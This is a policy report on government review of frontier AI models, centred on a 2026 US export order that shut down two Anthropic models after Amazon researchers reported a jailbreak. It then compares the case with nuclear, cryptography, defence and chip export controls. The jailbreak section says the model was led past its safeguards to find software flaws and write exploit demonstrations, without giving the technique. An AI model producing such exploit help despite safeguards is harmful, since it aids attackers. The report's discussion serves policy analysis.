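Large developers may also benefit. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that they have read the rules and helped shape them, while open-source developers largely missed the preview. A start-up that doesn't know the threshold can't tell investors whether its next model might need an extra month. Stan also describes a coalition of groups from the left and right that wants the framework published.

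But without the government, the developer would choose the first users alone. Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners itself, and any developer has a commercial reason to favour its best customers over a rural hospital. Officials who know which systems foreign hackers are targeting can improve the choice. The government could reduce the risk of favouritism by publishing its selection criteria and, once a model is on general sale, the partners' names.

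### How voluntary is it?

The left-leaning Center for American Progress describes the American scheme as licensing in all but name. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes a similar argument. Their best evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6, before the framework was finished. On 26 June, two weeks after the government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news", because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

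OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor. These events don't prove that officials threatened OpenAI, and the company may have agreed that a slower release was sensible. But Altman's words make it hard to call the delay OpenAI's own choice.

Supporters of voluntary testing prefer it to mandatory rules, the likely alternative. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that whoever holds office will eventually use any regulatory choke point as a political tool. It endorses a proposal for companies to show CAISI any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release, which would need no new law. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, whose members include major AI developers, also welcomed the order's voluntary approach.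 Their argument is stronger for the CAISI agreements than for the June order, because companies had cooperated with CAISI for almost two years before the government used export powers against any of them.

Some security specialists worry instead that the scheme is too weak. Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that voluntary programmes work only when they create "real accountability". She said the reporting of software flaws improved once companies had agreed channels, timelines and legal protection for those who reported them. Rajeev Gupta, who co-founded the insurance company Cowbell, doubted that the government could oversee frontier models alone and suggested a joint body funded by the laboratories and backed by a regulator. Developers' money would let the body hire more testers than CAISI can afford, but the testers would then depend on the companies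 whose models they examine.

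## What happens when a government orders a company to cut off access?

If a developer won't hold a model back, officials can try to order it to. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world from accessing two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all its customers that evening. The department withdrew the order 18 days later.

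### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and nobody had objected.

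Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 and found a jailbreak that got the model to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

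Officials and Anthropic describe the next day differently. One official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", but did not explain the threat. According to the Miami Herald, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or remove the model, and that "Dario refused".

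Everyone agrees that Anthropic could have taken the models down before the order and chose not to. The dispute is over how much time and information it had. Ninety minutes is long enough to switch off a model, but not to work out how serious a jailbreak is or repair a safeguard.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. By about 10 p.m., customers had lost access to both models.

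### A licence requirement for one company

The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. BIS doesn't have to publish a general rule first or accuse the company of breaking one. In August 2022 it sent such letters to Nvidia and AMD to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and published general rules about six weeks later.

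The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get an individual licence before exporting either model or giving a foreign national access to it, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. It did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report republished in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

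Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions that Lutnick cited. The first concerns exports that could help military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. But the letter covered foreigners of every nationality and did not say which military use the department feared. The second allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

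As with rented computing power, it is doubtful whether using Fable 5 counts as an export, because the customer receives only answers. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology to a foreign person. Giving a foreign engineer the model's weights would probably count as a release, but BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not.

The Commerce Department could argue that a model's answers are enough to count as a release, because a rival can use them to distil the model. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, the version that computers run, even though engineers can partly reconstruct source code from it. So the possibility of laborious copying doesn't seem enough to make something a release. This comparison works best for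 foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad does count as an export.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the letter. The department withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never settle how far this power extends.

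Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the letter before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said BIS had not consulted other departments through the process it uses for licence applications, and did not have to. The departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review those applications. Leaving them out makes a letter faster to issue, but it also excludes the people most likely to notice that a measure is too broad.

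### Why Americans lost access too

The letter left Americans and permanent residents free to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Suppose a software company in Ohio uses Fable 5 through an API, and one of its twenty programmers is a Canadian on a work visa. Anthropic sees only a single business account, so to obey the order it would need the company to identify the Canadian and block her, including from any internal tool that sends requests to Fable 5 automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to look for this kind of indirect access.

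Checking passports would not have been enough either, because the order allowed a German with a green card to use the model but not a German on a student visa. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to build a system for checking immigration documents. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom probably had the skills to fix the jailbreak.

A rule based on nationality doesn't address a jailbreak well, because a jailbreak works equally well for a criminal in Texas and one in Moscow. The order kept the model from both only because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones. Officials probably wrote it this way because export law was the quickest power available, and export law deals with foreigners. They could have limited the order to users in hostile countries, but Anthropic already blocked those countries, and distillers had evaded the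 blocks with false accounts.

### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington by Sunday 14 June, but talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the discussions had "yielded significant progress". He let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list at any time.

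*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense because officials could approve each of its users. Fable 5 was open to anyone, so officials had to rely on its safeguards instead.

On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 users see a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible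 to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

Anthropic also promised to:

- give officials more early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models;
- tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- share its threat reports with officials before publishing them, and join the government's clearinghouse for software flaws;
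- provide staff and computing power for government tests and joint research.

Some of these promises extend work that Anthropic had already been doing with the government for almost two years, though the order probably led the company to offer more.

Anthropic is also drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily someone could discover the technique. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two criteria. The government would have scored it much higher if officials believed that the jailbreak opened up abilities no other model had. With a shared scale, both sides would have known which tests to run, though the scale would not have settled their disagreement.

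### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

| Who | Account of the risk | Evidence the public can examine |
|---|---|---|
| US government | The jailbreak opened up dangerous hacking abilities in a model more capable than its rivals | No test results |
| Anthropic | The technique exposed only routine defensive work that other models can also do | A summary of its own tests |
| CAISI | Both the old and the new safeguards are extraordinarily strong | Only Anthropic's report of what CAISI's researchers concluded |
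| Security experts' open letter | Models of this class are good at finding flaws, but not uniquely good | The signatories' professional judgement |

Anthropic tested several other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report, and many less capable models found the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

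Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the open letter, which nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The signatories pointed out that GPT-5.5 and Kimi could do the same things (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). CyberScoop notes that the order did not cover OpenAI's Daybreak, which offers similar help finding and fixing flaws. The signatories asked the government to make AI policy through open rule-making and to give companies "appropriate time" to fix problems (Defense One, 2026).

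Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, is the most useful outside witness because she read Amazon's report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed disproportionate. Anthropic chose to show her the report, so she is not completely neutral, but her description fits the company's tests.

The government's best reply is that these comparisons cover only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5. A foreign intelligence service might have built on the same technique to reach the much greater abilities that the safeguards block. An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they did not reach Mythos's level. That risk would be a good reason to pause a model while testers try to extend the jailbreak. But Anthropic says the technique exposed none of those greater abilities,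 and the government has published nothing to contradict it. On the public evidence, the flaws Amazon found did not justify shutting down the model, though officials may have had other information.

Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic also relies on CAISI, but to support the opposite conclusion. Both claims could be true, because strong safeguards may still be too weak for a very capable model, or CAISI may have reached its favourable view only after the order. CAISI could clear this up by publishing a summary of what it tested and when.

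Officials had also been worried about foreign access since before the jailbreak. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) lists concern about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported reasons for the order. The *Washington Post*, as summarised by Herrera and Nolan, reported that the administration had approved 111 organisations for early access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off one such company when the government asked. Other news reports named SK Telecom, which denied any link to China.

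The *Post* also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the jailbreak gave officials an opportunity to impose a measure that some of them already wanted. That would help explain why they restricted foreigners' access instead of demanding a fix.

### What remains unpublished

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, listed in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026). They asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence claim and the technical evaluations behind it. They also asked whether the department had tested other models by the same standard, when it first warned Anthropic, and what criteria it would use to restore access.

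Bloomberg published the order on 16 June. Amazon's full report, CAISI's results and the complete list of organisations approved on 26 June do not appear to be public, and Kessler answered few of the members' questions in testimony. The government had a good reason to keep the jailbreak secret while it still worked. Now that Anthropic blocks it, a summary of the tests would reveal little to attackers. Without that summary, other developers cannot tell how serious a jailbreak has to be before they receive a similar order.

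### The dispute with the Pentagon

The government and Anthropic were already in conflict. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". This label allows the Pentagon to remove a company's products from its systems and forbid contractors to use them in Pentagon work. The government had never applied it to an American company before.

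No public evidence shows that this dispute caused the June order, which came from another department under a different law. But the dispute left little goodwill on either side. The Pentagon had reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, nine days before the order, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* reports that the Pentagon and the NSA also had a say in whether Fable 5 could return, so Anthropic had to satisfy a department it was suing. The Pentagon thought Claude's restrictions could block military work, while Commerce thought users could get past them too easily.

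Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside the first designation. The law behind it covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the judge held that openly enforcing a contract's terms was neither. She also called the designation "unlawful retaliation" for Anthropic's public statements about AI (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

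On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The law it considered covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates its product when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The judges did not dispute the California court's reading of the other law, but they rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim.

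The Pentagon can therefore keep excluding Claude from its own systems and its contractors' work for it, although other federal agencies may use the model. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in the government's favor three times since 2018.

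If the September ruling stands, it could make other developers more careful about working with the government. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, even though Anthropic had since resolved those problems. A company that supplies the Pentagon therefore risks giving it evidence for a later designation as a supply chain risk.

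### What the order achieved and cost

According to Anthropic, the government got both models taken offline about nine hours after it first called. The order also led to a better safeguard against one technique and a longer list of promises. Anthropic might have agreed to much of this without an order, but the government had first asked it to act, without success.

The order also put pressure on other developers. Kessler said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary review process in the president's June order. OpenAI accepted the limited launch of GPT-5.6 but objected to making such reviews a long-term practice.

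There is less evidence that the order kept the technology from foreign rivals. Fable 5 was offline for 19 of the 42 days between its launch and the White House's accusation that Moonshot had copied it. If the accusation is right, Moonshot collected what it needed in the three days before the shutdown or the three weeks after it ended.

Customers lost the model without warning. Axios reports that automated work stopped mid-task and that companies hurried to switch to rivals, including cheaper Chinese models. Glasswing partners were using Mythos 5 to find flaws when they lost access for two weeks or more, while attackers with other models could continue. The episode may also discourage companies from reporting jailbreaks to officials, since Amazon's report led to the shutdown of a product made by a company it partly owns. The lasting damage to Anthropic's business seems smaller than many feared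 in June. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November.

Allied governments learned that their hospitals, banks and security agencies could lose an American model overnight, for reasons Washington would not explain. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but the order made no exception for the institute's British staff. When G7 leaders met in France a few days later, Amodei urged them to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI rules. RUSI, a British defence think tank, reports in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that European leaders did not discuss the order with Trump at the summit.

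RUSI argues that the cut-off strengthens the case for "AI sovereignty", or relying less on foreign developers. It mentions a new European Commission package on technological independence and a plan by BAE Systems, Thales UK and others to build a British frontier model. The order did not cause these projects, which must have been in preparation before 12 June, but it gave their supporters a very good example. Building a competitive model would take years and a lot of money. Downloading an open model, often a Chinese one, is cheaper, and no government can switch off a copy that runs on a country's own servers. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

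Microsoft had tried to calm similar fears in Europe by promising to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there. Anthropic complied within hours and negotiated, which probably got the models back sooner but gave foreign customers less reassurance. The Commerce Department could have limited the damage by exempting vetted organisations in allied countries from the start. Its letter of 26 June shows it could write such an exemption, but the first organisations to benefit were American. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with officials to restore Mythos 5 to its partners abroad.

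## How have governments protected other strategic technologies?

Long before the order to Anthropic, governments had to deal with people and companies outside the state that held technology with military uses. At different times, these were physicists, mathematicians, arms makers and chip companies.

| Case | Who dealt with whom | What the holders received | What bound them | What leaked anyway |
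|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear physics, 1939–49 | Physicists with each other and with journal editors; later the government with its own laboratories | Little at first; later money and materials | A voluntary agreement, then criminal law | Important results in 1939 and 1940; the design of the bomb |
| Cryptography, 1975–2000 | The NSA with university researchers | Research grants and comments on their papers | Voluntary review of papers; export licences for products | Nearly everything, because researchers published it |
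| Defence contracting | The Pentagon with each contractor | Contracts, clearances and threat warnings | Contract terms and clearance rules | Aircraft and naval data, often from small suppliers |
| Lithography | The Dutch government with the manufacturer ASML and with Washington | Permission to export; security advice | Export licences | Software, technical files and know-how |
| Chipmaking in Taiwan and South Korea | Ministries, prosecutors and intelligence services with chipmakers | Quick criminal investigations | Laws that protect listed technologies | Manufacturing methods, mostly through employees |

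### The physicists' pact

In January 1939, physicists in New York learned that a uranium atom could split when a neutron hit it. If each split released enough neutrons to split two more atoms, the number of splits would double every round, and the eightieth round alone would split almost half a kilogram of uranium. The number of neutrons released per split was therefore the most important result for anyone thinking about a bomb.

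Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep such results to themselves. *Scientists with a secret*, by Weart, describes the plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record the date but delay printing, and cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies. Leading British physicists promised to support the plan, and a rival group in Washington agreed to hold back its papers. Enrico Fermi, the most prominent nuclear physicist in New York, thought secrecy was wrong but went along with the majority.

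Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join the pact. Its members doubted that everyone would keep to it, since as far as they knew it came from two refugees with little standing. They also feared losing credit for their work, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. A mistaken press release had led them to believe the Americans had already published the most important facts.

In April 1939 the French group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and both countries began official research.

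The American government did almost nothing to keep fission research secret. In April 1940 an admiral observing its uranium committee suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Two months later Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his position on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him every paper on fission before printing it. His group cleared harmless papers for publication and showed sensitive ones only to a few researchers. Breit expected to publish the sensitive papers eventually, with their original dates, so their authors would not lose credit.

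Within a few weeks the censorship covered all American fission research. The German army was defeating France at the time, which made secrecy much easier to accept than it had been a year earlier. Breit's task was also easier than Szilard's because he needed the agreement of a few editors instead of every laboratory.

Szilard had already persuaded some colleagues to hold back individual results. He failed with Fermi, who had found that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that it could be used in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, and held it back only when George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia University, asked him to. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's measurement might conceivably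 have changed the course of the war.

But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on fission. He took this as a sign that scientists in both countries were probably working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to say so.

### The Atomic Energy Act and the spies

Congress replaced wartime secrecy with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called Restricted Data for information about making atomic weapons and the materials in them. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) calls such information "born classified" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private scientist who has never worked for the government.

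By then the Soviet Union already had the most important secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Officials had also suspected the wrong people. In August 1940 an American military intelligence officer advised against employing Fermi or Szilard on secret work, wrongly calling Fermi a fascist and Szilard pro-German, according to The New York Review of Books.

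The Act also stopped the United States from sharing most nuclear information with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Britain then developed its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb thought that secrecy would fail. The founders of what became the Federation of American Scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept", according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. Others, including Szilard, warned officials that the ideas would spread and that many countries could make bombs if they had the material, CERN Courier reports. They were largely right, and the difficulty of getting the material has limited the number of nuclear powers more than secrecy about the physics has. Making enough uranium-235 or plutonium for a bomb takes large industrial plants that are expensive and hard to hide.

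A 1979 court case illustrated how weak a ban on information can be once the facts are scattered through public sources. A judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, although the author had used public material. The injunction ended after a newspaper published similar information.

### The NSA and the mathematicians

Until the 1970s, the NSA had a near-monopoly on American cryptography. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography. Each person has a public key that anyone can use to lock a message and a secret key that unlocks it, so strangers can communicate privately without first agreeing on a secret code. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), the NSA regarded the technique as classified, even though it accepted that the two men had used no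 secret material.

The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it couldn't break, or realise that it was already reading their messages. In July 1977 one of its employees, apparently acting on his own, warned a professional society that papers at its next conference might break arms export law. The conference went ahead, and Hellman presented his students' work himself because Stanford's lawyer thought a professor would be easier to defend in court.

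The following spring the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, to keep his own encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reason and mentioned no way to appeal, as Wallerstein explains in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982). After protests, the government withdrew the order in June 1978.

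The NSA's legal position was weak. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) reports that a 1978 Justice Department memorandum concluded that using the export rules to stop private scientists from publishing ideas about cryptography was unconstitutional. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, tried to get a new law, but his bill was "dead on arrival", according to an internal NSA history.

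Inman had more success when he visited universities and companies in California. He had wondered why anyone but governments and drug dealers would want strong codes. The researchers told him that businesses would soon need to protect their computers, a problem the NSA had not yet considered. He then asked for a joint study group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review of papers and in its place proposed a voluntary scheme:

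- the author sends a paper to the NSA at the same time as to a journal;
- the NSA returns it promptly and explains any changes it wants, as far as secrecy allows;
- an author who disagrees can ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser;
- the author and the journal can still publish whatever they like.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two. Wallerstein reports that it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Pierce, writing two years later, considered the scheme a failure and cited a description of it as "all but officially ignored". That seems too harsh, because Wallerstein puts the field's output at fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 papers in about two years would be almost a quarter of the total or more. Some researchers also cooperated without being asked. MIT, for example, routinely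 sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts.

But voluntary review could not stop an author from publishing a major discovery, the kind of "blockbuster" paper the NSA worried about. Inman recalled that the scheme fell apart after a decade because the uses for cryptography had grown so rapidly, whereas the National Research Council wrote in 1996 that it was still in effect. They could both be right if the scheme formally remained in place but most researchers ignored it.

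### Standards, grants and exports

The NSA had more influence over research money and technical standards than over papers. It began to fund unclassified cryptography, which gave some researchers a reason to stay on good terms with it. It also helped shape the Data Encryption Standard of 1977, which banks and many other businesses used.

The NSA wanted IBM, which had designed the system, to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56, according to Stanford Magazine. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try:

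64 to 56 bits: 2⁸ = 256 times easier to break

64 to 48 bits: 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times easier to break

Inman later explained that the aim was to protect companies from competitors but not from a determined state. That protection did not last. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. The NSA also made the standard stronger in one respect. The National Research Council notes that some of the agency's changes protected against a method of attack that few outsiders knew about at the time.

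Export rules were the government's remaining tool. In the mid-1990s, most encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits were still on the same export control list as weapons. The rules slowed American companies that wanted to sell one secure product worldwide, but foreign programmers could write their own encryption software, and free versions had circulated online since 1991. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* describes a National Research Council panel's 1996 call for looser controls. The government removed most restrictions on ordinary commercial encryption in 2000.

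Control of cryptography failed partly because people could discover the same mathematics independently. In 1997 Britain's GCHQ announced that its staff had secretly worked on public-key cryptography before the Stanford group, according to *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, an article from CSL, a University of Illinois laboratory. GCHQ lost its advantage within a few years, even though it had guarded the secret well.

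The damage to the NSA was smaller than Inman had feared, because few people outside governments bought strong encryption at first and many who used it made mistakes. He told Stanford Magazine that, looking back, he would have been more interested in how soon the new systems could protect companies. He gave the example of the theft of part of the design of the F-35, an American fighter aircraft.

### How the Pentagon binds its contractors

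The Pentagon relies mainly on contracts to control how thousands of private companies protect military secrets. To handle classified information, a company needs a facility clearance, which it can get only if a government agency or a cleared contractor sponsors it for particular work. Officials then check who owns and runs the company, and its senior managers need personal clearances. The company also has to appoint a security officer, set up a programme against insider threats, report suspicious approaches to its staff and let inspectors in.

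Foreign-owned companies can qualify for classified work, but under stricter conditions than most investment reviews impose. Under a proxy agreement, American citizens with security clearances run the business, and the foreign owner has a say only in a few major decisions, such as selling it. A special security agreement is less strict and lets the owner put its own people on the board as long as independent directors outnumber them. BAE Systems, a British arms company, runs its American subsidiary under a special security agreement.

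Contracts also require a company that detects an intrusion into a system holding sensitive but unclassified military data to report it within 72 hours and keep copies of the affected systems for 90 days. In return, the Pentagon sends contractors threat reports, some classified, and the NSA offers them free services such as a filter that blocks known hostile internet addresses. A company that breaks the rules can lose its clearance and the contracts that depend on it, which could put a firm that sells mainly to the military out of business.

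Foreign hackers have still stolen large amounts of military data. In 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data about the F-35. In 2018 the *Washington Post* reported that Chinese government hackers had stolen 614 gigabytes from a US Navy contractor, including plans for an anti-ship missile. Both newspapers said the material was sensitive but mostly not stored on classified networks.

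Small suppliers are especially vulnerable. In 2016 a hacker stole about 30 gigabytes of data on the F-35 and other military equipment from an Australian subcontractor with about 50 employees. An Australian official said that one person looked after all the firm's computers and that some of its systems still had default passwords. The firm held the export-controlled data lawfully, but nobody had checked whether it could protect the data.

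For years the Pentagon let most contractors assess for themselves how well they protected unclassified data. In November 2025 it began to phase in a scheme that requires many of them to pass an outside assessment before they can win a contract. This was 16 years after the report about the F-35, and complaints from small companies about the cost contributed to the delay.

### ASML, The Hague and Washington

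ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Inside each machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second to produce the light, and extremely smooth mirrors focus it. A machine weighs roughly 180 tonnes and contains parts from hundreds of suppliers.

The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export these machines. In 2018 it granted a licence to ship one to a Chinese customer. American officials spent the next year trying to stop the sale, according to a Reuters investigation published in January 2020. They first examined whether the machine contained enough American parts for them to block the export themselves, and reportedly found that it didn't, so they had to persuade the Dutch. When Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House in July 2019, officials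 gave him an intelligence report on what could happen if China obtained the technology. The Dutch government did not renew the licence, and ASML never shipped the machine.

Export limits on ASML's older machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, were harder to agree on because China was already buying many of them. Washington reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan in January 2023, and the Dutch licence requirement for the more advanced DUV models took effect that September. ASML used the months in between to ship machines it had already sold. At the end of 2023 the Dutch government partly revoked a licence for some of these models.

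ASML pushed back on what governments wanted. Its chief executive at the time, Peter Wennink, warned that China would learn to build the machines if it could not buy them. The company had a strong commercial interest in this argument because China was one of its largest markets.

The Dutch intelligence services, the AIVD and its military counterpart, the MIVD, have publicly described China as the greatest threat to the country's economic security. In May 2025 the defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that Chinese spying was increasing and focused on semiconductors. Little is public about what the services tell ASML directly. Some of the known thefts were the work of the company's own staff:

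- former employees in California took software to a start-up called XTAL, and in 2019 a court there awarded ASML $845 million;
- an employee in China took technical data, as ASML disclosed in February 2023, adding that this might have broken export rules;
- a Russian engineer who had worked at ASML passed chipmaking documents to a contact in Russia, and a Dutch court sentenced him to three years in prison in July 2025.

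ASML rejected press suggestions that the XTAL case was a Chinese state conspiracy. It won a huge award in California but had little chance of collecting it, because XTAL had gone bankrupt.

None of these thefts gave the thief a working EUV machine. But in December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light, though it had not yet made working chips. The engineers' experience apparently helped the project more than any stolen document did. People close to the project thought the machine might make working chips around 2030. If so, the Dutch licence decision of 2019 would have delayed China by about a decade, a good result for a control on one product from one company.

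### Taiwan's quick prosecution

Taiwan and South Korea list the technologies they most want to protect and punish anyone who takes them abroad. Taiwan amended its National Security Act for this purpose in 2022. Taiwan's list includes methods for making chips at 14 nanometres or below, along with the special gases, chemicals and equipment they require. Chipmakers use these figures to name generations of technology, and lower numbers are more advanced.

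The most important case so far began at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and Apple. Chen Li-ming, an engineer, left TSMC for the local subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells equipment to TSMC. From late 2023 to the first half of 2025, he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information about TSMC's 2-nanometre process, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). He photographed the material, which software that blocks file copying does not prevent. He wanted to help Tokyo Electron improve its etching machines, which cut patterns into silicon, and sell more of them to TSMC.

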